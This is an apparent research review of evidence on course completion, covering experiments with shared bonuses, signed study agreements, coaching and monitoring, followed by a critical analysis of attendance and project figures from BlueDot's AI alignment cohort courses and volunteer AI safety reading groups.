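| Bonus for own visits | 1.95 | $6.86 |
| Bonus shared with a classmate they had met | 2.37 | $4.87 |
| Bonus shared with a stranger | 1.75 | $2.90 |

Students who shared a bonus with a partner came more often than students with an individual bonus, but only if they had met the partner. Those paired with a stranger made about 0.6 fewer visits than students with an individual bonus, after adjusting for differences between the two years of the experiment. On money alone, all students with a partner should have come less often, because a shared bonus is worth less when the partner may not turn up, and 54% of partners fell short.

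Guilt is the most likely reason. Among survey respondents who had a known partner and made all four visits, 55% said they had not wanted to disappoint the partner, while 4% said they enjoyed going together. The researchers estimate that coordinated visits explain less than a fifth of the gain. A brief meeting was evidently enough to make students feel obliged to their partners. This is encouraging for anyone who runs a course by video call, although these students met in person and were in the same class.

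The scheme was cheap because about 18% of the students with a known partner made all four visits but got no bonus, as their partner hadn't. Students seem to have foreseen this. When Babcock and colleagues let another group choose, 97% preferred a bonus that depended only on themselves. Shared stakes, like deposits, therefore attract few volunteers. Having the choice seems to have helped in itself, as this group made about half a visit more than students assigned to the individual bonus.

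The size of the partner effect is uncertain. In the 2011 round, a known partner added 0.6 visits and raised the share of students who made all four by 17 percentage points. In the larger 2013 round, it added 0.25 visits, which could be chance, and didn't change that share. Pelloth and Hoffmann (2024) re-ran the analysis from *Letting Down the Team* and found that the results held up. That confirms the calculations, but it doesn't show whether a new group of students would behave the same way.

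In a similar experiment with 364 students at the university gym, sharing the bonus did not clearly increase visits overall. People who had not been going to the gym made about 1.5 more visits if their partner was already a regular. This suggests pairing unreliable participants with reliable ones, but the groups were small and the researchers warn against strong conclusions. The regulars tended to come less often when they had a partner, regardless of who the partner was.

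### Peers who watch or keep company

*Saving more in groups* (Kast, Meier and Pomeranz, 2018) reports two randomised trials with 2,687 clients of a microcredit lender in Chile. In the first, members of a savings group set goals in public, followed one another's progress and received non-financial rewards. Nobody lost money if another member failed to save. The paper reports that people in the groups made 3.7 times as many deposits as others and that their average balance almost doubled. A much higher interest rate had no effect on most people.

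A year later, the researchers tested how much of this came from the group. They replaced the meetings with weekly text messages about people's progress, and some people also had a "savings buddy". According to J-PAL's *The Use of Self-Help Groups as a Savings Commitment Device in Chile*, the messages increased savings almost as much as the groups had, and the buddy made no significant difference. Regular feedback may account for most of what the group achieved. That is good news for people who study alone, although the texts that Oreopoulos and his co-authors sent to college students all year did not improve the students' results.

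In other trials, peers have added little when they had nothing at stake. Naming an accountability partner did not raise completion in the trial across 247 online courses. In *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*, Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023) encouraged some high-school students in Ecuador to team up remotely with a classmate. Their study time rose by 0.07 standard deviations, which could be chance, and their test scores did not improve. In both trials the researchers only suggested a partner, and a student could ignore the suggestion without anyone noticing. A weekly group of eight would notice a missing member, but no trial here has tested such a group.

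### A signed promise

One inexpensive trial had impressive long-term results, though peers played at most a minor part in it. In *Soft Commitments, Reminders, and Academic Performance*, Himmler, Jäckle and Weinschenk (2019) invited new business students at a German university of applied sciences to sign an explicitly non-binding agreement to follow the recommended exam schedule. Students who got the offer signed up for, took and passed more exams. Letters without an agreement had no effect at that stage.

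*Helping Students to Succeed* (Brade, Himmler and colleagues, 2024) followed all 392 students for six years. After five years, 72% of those offered the agreement had graduated, compared with 57% of the control group. The gap then narrowed to 11 percentage points as some slower students in the control group finished. Students who had applied to the university late, whom the researchers treat as likely procrastinators, gained the most.

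Take-up was far higher than for deposits. All 115 students who attended the introductory lecture signed, although some may have felt pressured because everyone else in the hall was signing. The agreement and letters cost less than €3.50 per student per semester. Over the programme's seven semesters, that is at most €25 per student, or about €165 for each additional person who graduated within five years.

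This may have worked where planning prompts failed because the students accepted a ready-made plan, with a list of exams for each semester, instead of writing their own. The letters may also have helped. The university sent the students two each semester that referred to their promise, one of them with a copy of the signed agreement. In the group that received letters without any agreement, the graduation rate after five years was 6 points higher than in the control group, and the remaining difference of about 9 points between the two kinds of letter could be due to chance.

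The trial was also small, with about 130 students in each group, so the 15-point gain is quite likely an overestimate, as the first gains from planning prompts probably were. An organiser could still easily copy the idea by asking participants to sign the course timetable in the first session and sending them the signed copy halfway through.

### Advisers, coaches and volunteer teachers

The largest gain in this area comes from ASAP (Accelerated Study in Associate Programs), which the City University of New York created for students taking two-year degrees. The research organisation MDRC randomly assigned 896 low-income students who needed remedial classes to either ASAP or the usual services. After three years, 40% of the ASAP group had graduated, compared with 22% of the others.

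ASAP students had to see an adviser regularly, and each adviser looked after 60 to 80 students instead of 600 or more. Students also had to study full-time, and they received tutoring, free textbooks, free public transport and a waiver for any tuition that their grants did not cover. The trial shows that the whole package works, but not how much of the gain is due to the adviser. The package cost about $16,300 more per student over three years, but CUNY still spent less per degree on ASAP students than on students outside the programme because so many more of them graduated.

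A trial of student coaching by the education researchers Eric Bettinger and Rachel Baker comes closer to isolating the effect of having a person involved. A company called InsideTrack used lotteries to decide which of about 13,500 students at eight American universities would get a coach. For two semesters, the coaches called students regularly to discuss their goals, use of time and obstacles, but didn't teach the subject. A year after the start, about 49% of the coached students were still enrolled, compared with 44% of the rest, and a smaller gap remained a year after the coaching ended. Many of the students were older than typical undergraduates, so the result is more relevant to working adults than most of the evidence here. The coaching cost roughly $1,000 per student, or close to $20,000 for each additional student still enrolled after a year.

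Volunteers would cost much less. *TeachNow* (Malik, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a free six-week programming course with about 9,000 students and 600 volunteer teachers. A volunteer with 20 minutes to spare could press a button, and the software offered help to students working on an assignment at that moment, one at a time, until someone accepted. Volunteers helped 375 students this way, for an average of about half an hour each. The paper reports that a single session raised retention by almost 15%.

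For two weeks, the software could offer help only to a randomly chosen 35% of students. The researchers compared the students who accepted help, rather than everyone in that 35%, with students in the excluded group who were working on the same assignment at the same moment and had made almost the same progress. The matching was careful, but only about a third of the students who received an offer ever accepted one, and those who did may have been keener. Malik and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but take some reassurance from how alike the two groups looked in the days before the session. Matching on progress would tend to produce that similarity anyway.

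The system suits students who are stuck, because they get help while the problem is still on the screen, without having to ask for it.

### Monitoring in Ecuador

Asanov and colleagues ran their experiments with more than 45,000 high-school students in 1,151 schools, before and during the COVID-19 school closures. The students worked through online lessons in statistics, languages and entrepreneurship. In one experiment, the researchers randomly divided schools into two groups. In one group, only teachers could see their classes' progress. In the other, education ministry staff could see it too, received weekly reports on each school, and contacted teachers whose classes fell behind.

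After eight weeks, students in the centrally monitored schools had spent about two hours more on the lessons and completed two more of them, though this result just missed the usual threshold for significance. In week 9 the ministry wrote to all schools urging them to finish. Students in the other schools then crammed, and by week 11 the two groups had studied for about the same time. The monitored students still did better on a test of what they had learned, by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. This may be because they had worked more evenly through the term, since there is evidence that spaced study is better.

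This cost less than 60 cents per student because the ministry already employed the teachers and could remind them that the course was part of their job. Other teachers in the study got text messages saying that their classes were being monitored, but the messages came with no additional monitoring. Their students studied slightly less, if anything. Encouraging emails to teachers and on-screen encouragement for students had no clear effect either. Lottery tickets for completed lessons increased study time by about 76 minutes, at a cost of 17 cents per student, but did not measurably increase knowledge.

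The gain from monitoring came from schools with below-average exam results, while schools with good results did just as well without it. Every school in the experiment had teachers, so the trial compares two levels of supervision and does not show what happens when nobody supervises a course.

### Strength of evidence and cost

The ranking below starts with the best-supported part and gives weight to random assignment, trial size, and whether the gain lasted.

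| Part | Best evidence | Cost per learner | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who follows up | Large randomised trials of coaching and monitoring, with modest gains | Under $0.60 (monitoring) to about $1,000 (coaching) | School pupils; university students, many of them older |
| A signed promise with reminders | One small randomised trial with a large gain over six years | Up to €25 | University students |
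| Peers with a shared reward | Randomised trials lasting two weeks, with mixed results | About $12 in payments | University students |
| A timetable | No randomised trial of scheduled release; observational gaps from near zero to over 30 points | Almost nothing | Open online learners |

Ranked by cost alone, the order is nearly the reverse. A timetable is worth having because it costs almost nothing and a group can't meet without one, even though the evidence that it raises completion is weak. There is better evidence for paying someone to follow up with learners, but few free courses could afford professional coaching for everyone. They could reserve it for people who miss a session, or rely on volunteers.

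The results from Ecuador, CUNY, Santa Barbara and the German university all come from school or college students, and may not hold for adults who study alignment by choice. In Ecuador the average student in the control group completed 23.6 of 27 lessons, because the lessons were schoolwork. When the government made the course a condition of graduating, 82% of the control group finished everything, compared with 55% and 70% in the phases without that rule. The phases covered different regions, so the comparison is rough. Volunteer facilitators can't motivate learners with a diploma, as an adviser or ministry can. Students may also feel guiltier towards a classmate they will see again in lectures.

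Like many learners on the open online courses, the Chilean savers were adults with no degree at stake. But saving differs from studying, and the evidence on open courses is mostly observational. *Meet Me in the Middle* (Joyner, 2022) helps set expectations for working adults. It describes an online master's degree in computer science whose students are mostly professionals in their mid-thirties. They pay $540 per class plus fees, face hard deadlines and work toward a full degree, which takes three years on average. By the summer of 2021, 37% to 45% of each intake from 2014 to early 2019 had dropped out.

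## BlueDot's cohort courses on AI alignment, 2021 to 2026

Most people who take BlueDot's alignment courses have other commitments, and someone who stops loses only a certificate. Almost everything we know about how many people stay comes from BlueDot's own staff, who have written frankly about what went wrong but have never run a randomised trial of the format.

### The 2021 course

The course began in Cambridge, where newcomers to an open reading group on AI safety tended not to come back. Richard Ngo, a PhD student there, put together a fixed curriculum, and ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it between January and March 2021. That summer EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement, offered a revised version online as AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The organiser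 expected about 50 applications, received around 260, and accepted 168 people.

After an introduction to machine learning, participants spent seven weeks in groups of about five, matched by how much they already knew. Each week they read for about two hours and then joined a 90-minute video call with a facilitator. After the seven weeks, they could spend about ten hours over four weeks on an optional project of their own.

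About 120 of the 168 people accepted (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions, meaning six or more of the seven. That is a high rate, especially since the 168 include people who never turned up. But the count is approximate. EA Cambridge apparently relied on forms that facilitators filled in after each session, and BlueDot staff later described such reports as patchy. The course also ran during the pandemic, when lockdowns may have given people more free evenings.

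About half of the participants answered the final survey. They rated the discussions 7.8 out of 10, the readings 7.5, the projects 6.6 and the written exercises 5.7. Many said that the weekly call got them to do the reading, but many people skipped the exercises because facilitators didn't ask about them. The group evidently held people accountable only for work it was going to discuss.

By 2024 BlueDot had made some of the exercises part of the discussion. In an activity called "teach-swap-explain", each participant looks into a different topic beforehand and teaches it to a partner in the session. It became one of the most popular parts of the course, and participants said it made them feel obliged to prepare. The Santa Barbara experiment gives some reason to believe them, since students visited a study room more often if a classmate they had met stood to lose by their absence. The activity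 has the same weakness as that arrangement, because a partner who hasn't prepared spoils it for both people, as one participant complained.

### Attendance in 2024

Dewi Erwan, who had organised the 2021 course, co-founded BlueDot Impact in 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, at the start of 2023 the course was still a static web page, and staff had no reliable record of who attended or who did the reading. Without those records, they could not have calculated a completion rate. During 2023 they built a video-call system that logs who joins, so the March 2024 course was BlueDot's first alignment course with reliable attendance figures.

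People accepted to BlueDot's March 2024 AI alignment course confirmed their place by submitting their weekly availability. Of those who confirmed, 93% attended the first meeting, an icebreaker. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 74% of participants attended the last taught session, seven weeks later. Four weekly project sessions followed, and 39% attended the last one. By early July, 36% had submitted a project.

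The June course had an extra taught session, which made it a week longer. Attendance at the last taught session was 67%. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives the March figure as 71% instead of 74%, without explaining the change, so attendance fell by either four or seven points. Jones thinks the extra week probably caused the fall. This is plausible, but a slightly different mix of people could also have caused it.

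| Course | Attended last taught session | Attended last project session | Submitted a project | Submissions ÷ attendance at last taught session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, February 2023 | 44% (estimate) | not recorded | 17% | 39% |
| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Alignment, March 2024 | 74% | 39% | 36% | 49% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | not reported | 50% | 75% |

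(The pandemics course was a BlueDot course in the same format on a different subject.)

Jones compares the March figures with completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week online courses. The comparison is biased in BlueDot's favor because its participants had applied and been selected. In addition, BlueDot's 74% counts anyone who joined one particular video call, whereas the other rates generally count people who passed.

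A stricter count gives a much lower figure for the same course. Only about 30% of participants were "highly engaged", which BlueDot defines as missing at most one session. This is a little harsh, because someone who missed their scheduled session apparently counted as absent even if they made it up with another group. Most people who were still there at the end of the taught part had therefore missed at least two sessions, and a rule that excluded people for two absences would have removed many of them.

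BlueDot Impact reports that professionals attended the most sessions, averaging 7.6, compared with 5.9 for undergraduates and 4.5 for a few high-school students whom it had chosen partly for their commitment. It suggests that this is because people with jobs have regular hours, professionals who sign up for an evening course are more serious than the average undergraduate, and experienced people are better at turning up on time.

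About half of the gap between professionals and undergraduates comes from people who never started. Among those who attended at least one session, professionals averaged 8.5 and undergraduates 7.6. These figures imply that about one professional in ten, and more than one undergraduate in five, never attended. That is hard to reconcile with 93% reaching the icebreaker, unless the overall averages include people whom BlueDot accepted but who never confirmed a place. If they do, BlueDot's write-ups of one course use at least two different starting groups.

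Good attendance was not associated with good projects. PhD students submitted high-quality projects most often (27%). Postdocs and professors did so least often (6%), although they presumably know at least as much about research as PhD students do. BlueDot suggests this is because PhD students have the most control over their time.

How people heard of the course also predicted whether they stayed. The average dropout rate was 17%, but it was 7% among people who found the course through a search engine and 33% among those who came through LinkedIn advertisements. The groups were small, especially the LinkedIn one. Even so, an organiser who buys more advertising may see completion fall even if the course stays the same.

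Almost all the participants BlueDot Impact interviewed from the June course said they did every required reading, often because they felt committed to their group or to BlueDot's staff. One had previously studied an older version of the curriculum alone and regretted not having started with the facilitated course. The interviewers also invited several people who had dropped out, but none replied. Everyone interviewed had stayed until about week 10, so the interviews can't show whether the people who left had felt the same commitment.

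### Switching groups

Participants who couldn't make their usual session could join another group that week. In March 2024 BlueDot received 1,052 requests to switch. Its software handled most of them, but staff had to handle about 158, usually because no group with a free place met at a time that suited the participant. Software faults also increased the number of manual requests, and undergraduates made more than their share of them. Jones describes these requests as the worst sort of administrative work because they were urgent and seldom had a good solution.

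Before BlueDot automated the process, moving one person took five to ten minutes. At that rate the March requests would have taken between 88 and 175 hours, so a small organisation that copies the rule without the software should expect a lot of work. BlueDot eventually made people give a reason before asking for a manual switch, and requests fell. Jones acknowledges that some people may have missed the session instead of asking.

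Switching groups lets someone with a work trip keep up with the course, which addresses one of the most common reasons for stopping. It may also make participants feel less obliged to attend, because people feel obliged to those they have met. In Santa Barbara, students did not come in more often when they shared a bonus with a stranger. Some participants who switched told BlueDot that their new group welcomed them, while others felt less connected and were more hesitant to speak. Those who stayed in their original groups also noticed the effects, and one wrote that their group had only two or three regulars.

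Jones thought BlueDot had the balance between flexibility and stable groups about right. His figures can't confirm this, because he doesn't compare the completion rates of people who switched and people who stayed. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since people with chaotic schedules switch more and have more trouble finishing.

### Removing absentees

In March 2024 BlueDot introduced software that removed anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Staff had previously done this by hand, and not very consistently.

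Jones saw no obvious benefit from the rule. If it had worked, absences should have fallen sharply at the third project session, because the software would by then have removed everyone who had missed the first two. They fell by only 3%. But this was a poor test, because a fault made the software wrongly remove some people, and it may have wrongly kept others. Participants who were still attending received emails telling them they were off the course, and staff had to deal with the confusion.

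Very few of the people the software correctly removed got in touch to object. Most had probably already left, in which case removing them mainly corrected the list of names. That still helps facilitators, who can't run activities planned for eight people when only four attend.

Removing absent participants can also raise a group's attendance rate without changing what anyone does. If six of the ten people on a group's list attend, the rate is 60%. Taking the other four off the list raises it to 100%. Organisers who remove people should still calculate the attendance rate from the number who started.

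The library experiment also suggests that strict weekly requirements can shut out people who fall behind but would have caught up. A participant who misses two weeks because of illness or a work deadline may be in the same position. After March, Jones planned to be stricter with people who had many absences and no good reason, which at least leaves room to ask why someone was absent.

### Groups that shrink

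Groups on these courses shrank as people left, some much faster than others. In 2021 a few groups lost all their members while others thrived, so the organisers planned to train facilitators and match participants better.

Those may help, but chance alone would produce some very small groups. Suppose each member of a group of eight decides independently whether to come. At an attendance rate of 74%, as at the end of the taught part in March, three or fewer people would turn up about 3% of the time. That rises to 28% of the time at the first project session's attendance rate of 54%, and to 62% at the last one's rate of 39%. In a course with dozens of groups, several would collapse even if every facilitator were excellent. Real groups probably vary more than this, because a poorly attended session makes the next one less appealing.

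BlueDot usually aimed for at most eight or nine people per group and kept project groups smaller. When a group became too small, staff either moved people into it or disbanded it and moved its members to other groups. This is easier when there are many groups, because a displaced participant is more likely to find another that meets at a convenient time.

Disbanding a group spares its remaining members an empty call, but they lose the people they knew and often their regular time. In June, some participants and facilitators found this frustrating. Jones says that BlueDot gave one group and its facilitator little warning and no chance to carry on, which was probably a mistake. A group of three may prefer to stay together, and organizers can easily ask them.

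### The project phase

BlueDot's biggest improvement was in the share of participants who submitted a project, which rose from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024.

The two rises seem to have happened in different ways. The last column of the table divides project submissions by attendance at the last taught session, which roughly measures how many of the people who reached that session went on to finish a project. Between February 2023 and March 2024 this ratio rose from 39% to 49%, while attendance at the last taught session rose from 44% to 74%. More people submitted projects mainly because more were still attending when the project phase began. In June slightly fewer people reached the last taught session, but the ratio rose to 75%.

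BlueDot Impact says its project phase was "totally unstructured and not helpful" in February 2023. By March 2024 the phase had weekly sessions, and participants had an exercise in the last taught week to come up with a project idea. BlueDot also refunded project costs, typically with a grant of about £200. Most applicants said that without a grant they would have done a much poorer project or none. One participant had assumed that running some AI models would cost thousands of pounds, but calculated the cost for the application, found it was about £10, and paid it themselves.

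Even so, many people left as the projects began. Attendance went from 75% to 74% between the last two taught sessions, then fell to 54% at the first project session. People in Harvard's online courses were also more likely to leave at the end of a chapter, but BlueDot's drop was much larger. The change was unusually abrupt at BlueDot because, after eight weeks together, participants moved to new groups, often at new times, to do a different kind of work. Facilitators reported that the new groups were less engaged and lost more people, and Jones calls the reshuffle a mistake.

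Some of the fall in attendance came from participants who were still taking the course. Several met their facilitator one to one instead of joining the group, and others skipped sessions to work on their projects. But the share who submitted a project was slightly below the share who attended the last session, so few people can have been working on projects without attending.

For the June course, BlueDot made several changes at once:

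- participants stayed in the same group for the project phase
- a template helped them write a project proposal
- they set goals and reported on them at weekly check-ins
- they had to give one another feedback
- they could look at good projects from earlier courses
- a second template helped them write up the result

Jones thinks these changes may have caused the improvement but is uncertain which of them did. BlueDot had also tried giving people feedback on their projects, but he rules that out as the cause without explaining how.

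Some evidence supports individual changes. BlueDot had already kept groups together on its governance course that spring, and early figures suggested that more people carried on into the project phase. In interviews, several June participants said the proposal template had led them to better ideas and made them more confident. Many said the main benefit of the project sessions was having to set a goal for the week. Clark and colleagues similarly found that university students did more practice exams when they set themselves a target number. But BlueDot's participants were describing what they valued, which may not be what kept them going.

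The rise from 36% to 50% is itself unlikely to be chance. With only 200 people in each course, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The measured gap may be slightly too large, because Jones expected late submissions to raise the March figure by one to three points.

The harder problem is that other things changed between March and June. BlueDot advertised on different platforms and rewrote its application questions, so different people may have joined. It also planned to state the project's time commitment more clearly on the pages people read before applying. This would put off people who didn't want to do a project, which would raise the submission rate even without any change in the project phase.

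The certificate rules may also have mattered. In March, someone who had attended almost every taught session could get a certificate without submitting a project. At another time, BlueDot required a project submission. When Jones wrote about the March course in July, he had not yet published a rule for June. If the stricter rule applied in June, people who wanted the certificate had a new reason to finish.

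The quality of the projects is even harder to compare. Judges rated 56% of the June submissions as high-quality, up from 42% in March, and the share of all participants who submitted a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%. But BlueDot first recruited judges through a formal hiring round in June, and the new judges may have been more generous, despite a written scoring guide.

BlueDot could have settled part of this with a trial. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a rise from 36% to 50% takes about 200 people in each condition. Members of a group influence one another, so BlueDot would have to assign whole groups to the old or the new arrangement, which requires more people. With groups of six whose members' results are mildly correlated (0.1 on a scale where 1 means that a group always finishes or stops together), the trial would need about 300 in each condition. BlueDot says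 it trained 3,500 people in 2024 across all its courses, so it could have combined several intakes to reach that number. The trial could test stable groups separately from templates. Templates take a few hours to write and don't require people to meet at a set time, so if they account for most of the gain, people studying alone could benefit too.

### Careers after the 2022 course

BlueDot teaches these courses to get more people working on AI safety, and it values completion mainly as a step towards that. The best evidence on careers covers people who took the course in 2022, when there were 450 applications and 342 offers.

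In January 2024 BlueDot staff looked up all 342 people online and sent them a survey. Staff had judged from the applications that 18 of them, or 5%, were already working on AI safety when they joined. Two years after joining, 123 were doing so roughly full-time, by the staff's count. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

BlueDot claims to have caused only part of the increase. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans for doing so. BlueDot claims only that the course helped these people find suitable work sooner and do it better. The other 20 had planned a different career or made no career plans, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By its own estimate, the course changed the direction of at most 20 careers, or about 6% of the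 people it accepted. At £440 per student, that is around £7,500 per changed career, if the estimate is right and ignoring the help given to the other 85.

It may not be right. The organisation that ran the course also decided who counted as working on AI safety and whose plans had changed. The field was growing quickly in those two years, and some people with no plans in early 2022 would have entered it without the course. The error could also go the other way, because someone with vague but hopeful plans might have given up without the course. The 100 or so rejected applicants would offer a rough comparison, though BlueDot had presumably turned away those it thought least promising. Admitting borderline applicants at random would give a much better one.

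The follow-up also provides little evidence on whether completing the course mattered. BlueDot had no proper attendance records in 2022, so it can't compare the careers of people who finished with those of people who left in week three, and the 342 include both. The figures do show that many career changes can follow a course whose completion rate is unknown.

Completion rates and career outcomes seem to diverge sometimes. Some of the strongest applicants in March 2024 told BlueDot that they saw no need for a course project because they already did similar work in their jobs. Skipping the project would lower the completion rate, even though these were the very people BlueDot hoped to help. A 2021 participant who had been considering AI safety work for five years decided after doing the readings that it wasn't the right path. That person may well have finished the course but would count as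 a failure in a career survey. Settling the question in seven weeks is still a good result for the participant.

An organiser would learn more by recording whether each person finished the course and whether they later worked in the field. If people who leave early are as likely to work in the field as people who finish, getting more of them to finish is not worth much effort. If they are less likely to, it could be worth the effort, though the difference could also arise because keener people finish more often and look harder for jobs.

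### The courses in 2026

From late 2025, BlueDot replaced its old courses with new, shorter ones. *Technical AI Safety*, which covers much of the same material as the old alignment course, has six units. *AGI Strategy*, which BlueDot recommends taking first, has five. Participants can take either course at one unit a week or one a day.

BlueDot has not published completion rates for either format. It says it has trained about 12,000 people, but that figure doesn't separate those who finished from those who only started. It also says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. The 25% isn't comparable with the 36% from 2022 because it covers only people who completed a course, allows six months instead of two years, and uses a description that could include jobs outside AI safety.

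In the March 2024 course, attendance fell from 93% at the icebreaker to 74% at the last taught session seven weeks later, a loss of about 3% of the remaining people each week. We can guess that a course with six weekly sessions would end with about 79% attendance if it lost people at the same rate. The gain from cutting weeks might be smaller, because attendance had nearly stopped falling by the end of the March course.

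Completion is harder to predict for the one-week format. Hardly anyone should leave within six days if people usually leave because of things that happen over time, such as a new project at work or fading interest. But the readings are the same, so people who find them too hard could still leave. The intensive format also leaves no time to catch up. A participant who falls ill for two days misses a third of the technical course, and someone stuck on interpretability has an evening to work it out instead of a week. Present bias should matter less, because a person who has taken a week off work has already made the largest sacrifice and has little else to do each day.

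Even if BlueDot published both rates, they wouldn't show whether the format affects completion, because people choose their format. Those who can clear a whole week have understanding employers, savings or long holidays, and have usually thought harder about enrolling than someone who gives up one evening a week. Because *AGI Strategy* has the same content in both formats, BlueDot could run a trial by asking applicants who are free for either to be assigned at random.

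The project is now a separate course, the *Project Sprint*, which people can apply for once they finish *Technical AI Safety*. They get 30 hours instead of the earlier 20, and weekly mentoring from an expert who can help when their code doesn't work. But they now have to apply at the point where the old course lost most people. The taught course's completion rate will look better than it did when a project was part of it, but fewer people may produce one. To compare the two designs, BlueDot would have to measure what share of the people who start *Technical AI Safety* go on to submit a project, and compare it with the 50% of June 2024.

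Its attendance rules had become fairly lenient on paper by November 2025. BlueDot Impact's *Policies* asked participants to do the required reading, arrive on time and attend every week. Those who couldn't make their usual session were to join another group, in advance if possible, and those who missed a week altogether were to catch up with their facilitator. People who broke the rules might get a written warning. BlueDot would remove them only "in very rare cases", after taking illness and emergencies into account. The automatic removal after two absences does not appear. (BlueDot has since given its attendance rules a page of their own on its new website, and may have changed them.)

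BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Fast-Track*, a one-week, 15-hour course in 2025, required participants to attend all five discussions to earn a certificate. If participants have a 90% chance of making each session, independently of the others, only 59% will attend all five, while 92% will attend at least four. On those assumptions, allowing one absence would raise the completion rate by about 33 percentage points. It would also give participants who miss one session a reason to attend the rest.

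## Reading groups run by volunteers and universities

BlueDot's course grew out of an open reading group in Cambridge, which was at first the only regular activity there for people interested in AI safety. Members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers drifted away because they couldn't follow the discussion or tell whether they were supposed to know machine learning already. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas, and attendance stayed low.

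The group mixed people of very different levels and had no sequence to help beginners catch up. Someone who came ten weeks in a row would have discussed ten separate texts, most of them written for readers who already knew the field. Because new people could join at any meeting, the group could never cover the basics once and move on.

Other open groups have had similar trouble. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe a fortnightly discussion group at the University of British Columbia that drew six to nine people, whose perspectives differed so much that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding. The university's drop-in policy reading group averaged about five people, and Lucy and Josh advise other organisers to ask for more commitment if they can. Members of Harvard's student group read a new paper each week, but in the comments on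 *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), one organiser recommends a more structured format unless most members already know about as much as someone who has finished an introductory course.

Most groups now teach beginners separately, in a fixed order. UBC sorted its introductory groups by availability and rough level of technical knowledge. AISST, the Harvard group, expected participants in its spring 2026 *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* to know the basics of machine learning, and organisers could group them by experience. But few people can join a fixed sequence in week five, so a group that loses members can't easily replace them.

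### AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab runs introductory courses for many local groups at once. It handles applications and scheduling centrally, and volunteers lead the discussions. AIS Collab Germany has published figures for two rounds, in which it accepted almost all applicants. Participants studied either alignment or governance, mostly in online groups.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
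| Applied | 118 | 83 |
| Accepted | over 95% | 82 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
| Completed, as a share of those who attended | 48% | 63% |
| Projects submitted | fewer than 5 | 2 |

In winter, more people dropped out before their first session (55) than after it (33). Turnout was much better in summer, and the difference was larger than chance would explain. Completion among people who attended also rose, but this could be chance because only about 60 people attended each round.

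Weekly attendance makes that rise look more doubtful. In winter, attendance fell from about 90% of active participants to about 40% by week 8. In summer, it started at 78%, fell to 38% by week 6 or 7, and ended at about 48%, or about 29 people. Yet 38 people completed the summer round, so completion can't have required attending the last session. AIS Collab Germany doesn't define completion, and if the rule changed between the rounds, the two completion rates aren't comparable.

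The no-shows also affected the people who stayed. The winter round had 12 to 14 groups, with about nine applicants each. About five per group ever attended, and at 40% attendance a typical group would have been down to two participants and a moderator, unless the organisers merged some groups. One more absence, which would matter little in an eight-person discussion, would then have left one participant talking to the moderator.

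AIS Collab Germany mainly proposes asking more of participants, through compulsory exercises, a final quiz or exam, stricter rules for certificates, and a compulsory project with a small prize. These changes might well make people learn more, but if the winter round had required a project and nobody had behaved differently, at most four of the 63 attendees (6%) would have finished. Optional projects did no better at UBC, where nobody did one during reading break and two people came to a later one-day sprint. Half of BlueDot's participants submitted a project, but only after BlueDot added weekly sessions, templates and goals.

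Other proposals deal more directly with people dropping out before the first session. AIS Collab Germany wants to state the time commitment clearly, ask applicants when they are available, and form groups around the times they share. This takes little effort, and people who can't make any of the times find out before taking a place.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The German report also covers spring 2025, when 372 people applied and AI Safety Collab accepted 312 and placed 236 in groups. The spaces for attendance, completions and projects are blank. The organisers describe the 76% of accepted applicants who became "active" as an improvement on 73% in summer 2024, but the 2024 figure counts people who attended a session, while the 2025 figure counts people assigned to a group. Turnout in 2025 was probably lower than 76%, since some people in any round never attend their assigned group.

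ENAIS, the European network that runs the project, advertised a 63% completion rate in its call for the summer 2025 round. AI Safety Collab had already used that figure in a January 2025 plan, before any of that year's rounds. The figure matches the 38 out of 60 from summer 2024, so it leaves out the worse winter round and everyone who never turned up.

By December 2025, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (Lili and Dennis, 2025) advertised a rate of 54%, but it doesn't specify which rounds the figure covers or who counted as a starter. The rate may really have fallen, given how fast the programme had grown. But the two German rounds together give 55%, so the choice of rounds could explain the whole drop.

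The winter 2026 course was much shorter, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, and its facilitators were unpaid. Because it ended in week five, it avoided the late weeks in which attendance had been lowest, so its completion rate should be higher even if people left just as fast. AI Safety Collab has published no completion figure for it. The page for its Better Futures Fellowship, a nine-week online programme on a related subject, lists 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 courses, but not how many finished. The fellowship expects every participant to publish a piece of work, as the German organisers had proposed.

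### Technical and policy groups

The Harvard and MIT student groups ran a much larger introductory programme in autumn 2022. More than 230 people applied, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups on technical alignment. About 60 were still attending near the end of the term, when the organisers wrote their update. Two governance groups still had 14 of their 15 members.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025 2026*, reports a similar gap three years later.

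| Introductory groups | People who joined | Share still there at or near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, technical, 2022 | about 130 | 46% |
| Harvard and MIT, governance, 2022 | 15 | 93% |
| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | about 126 | 50% |
| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | about 43 | 85% |

(The Georgia Tech numbers are of people accepted, and the organisers call their attendance figures rough.)

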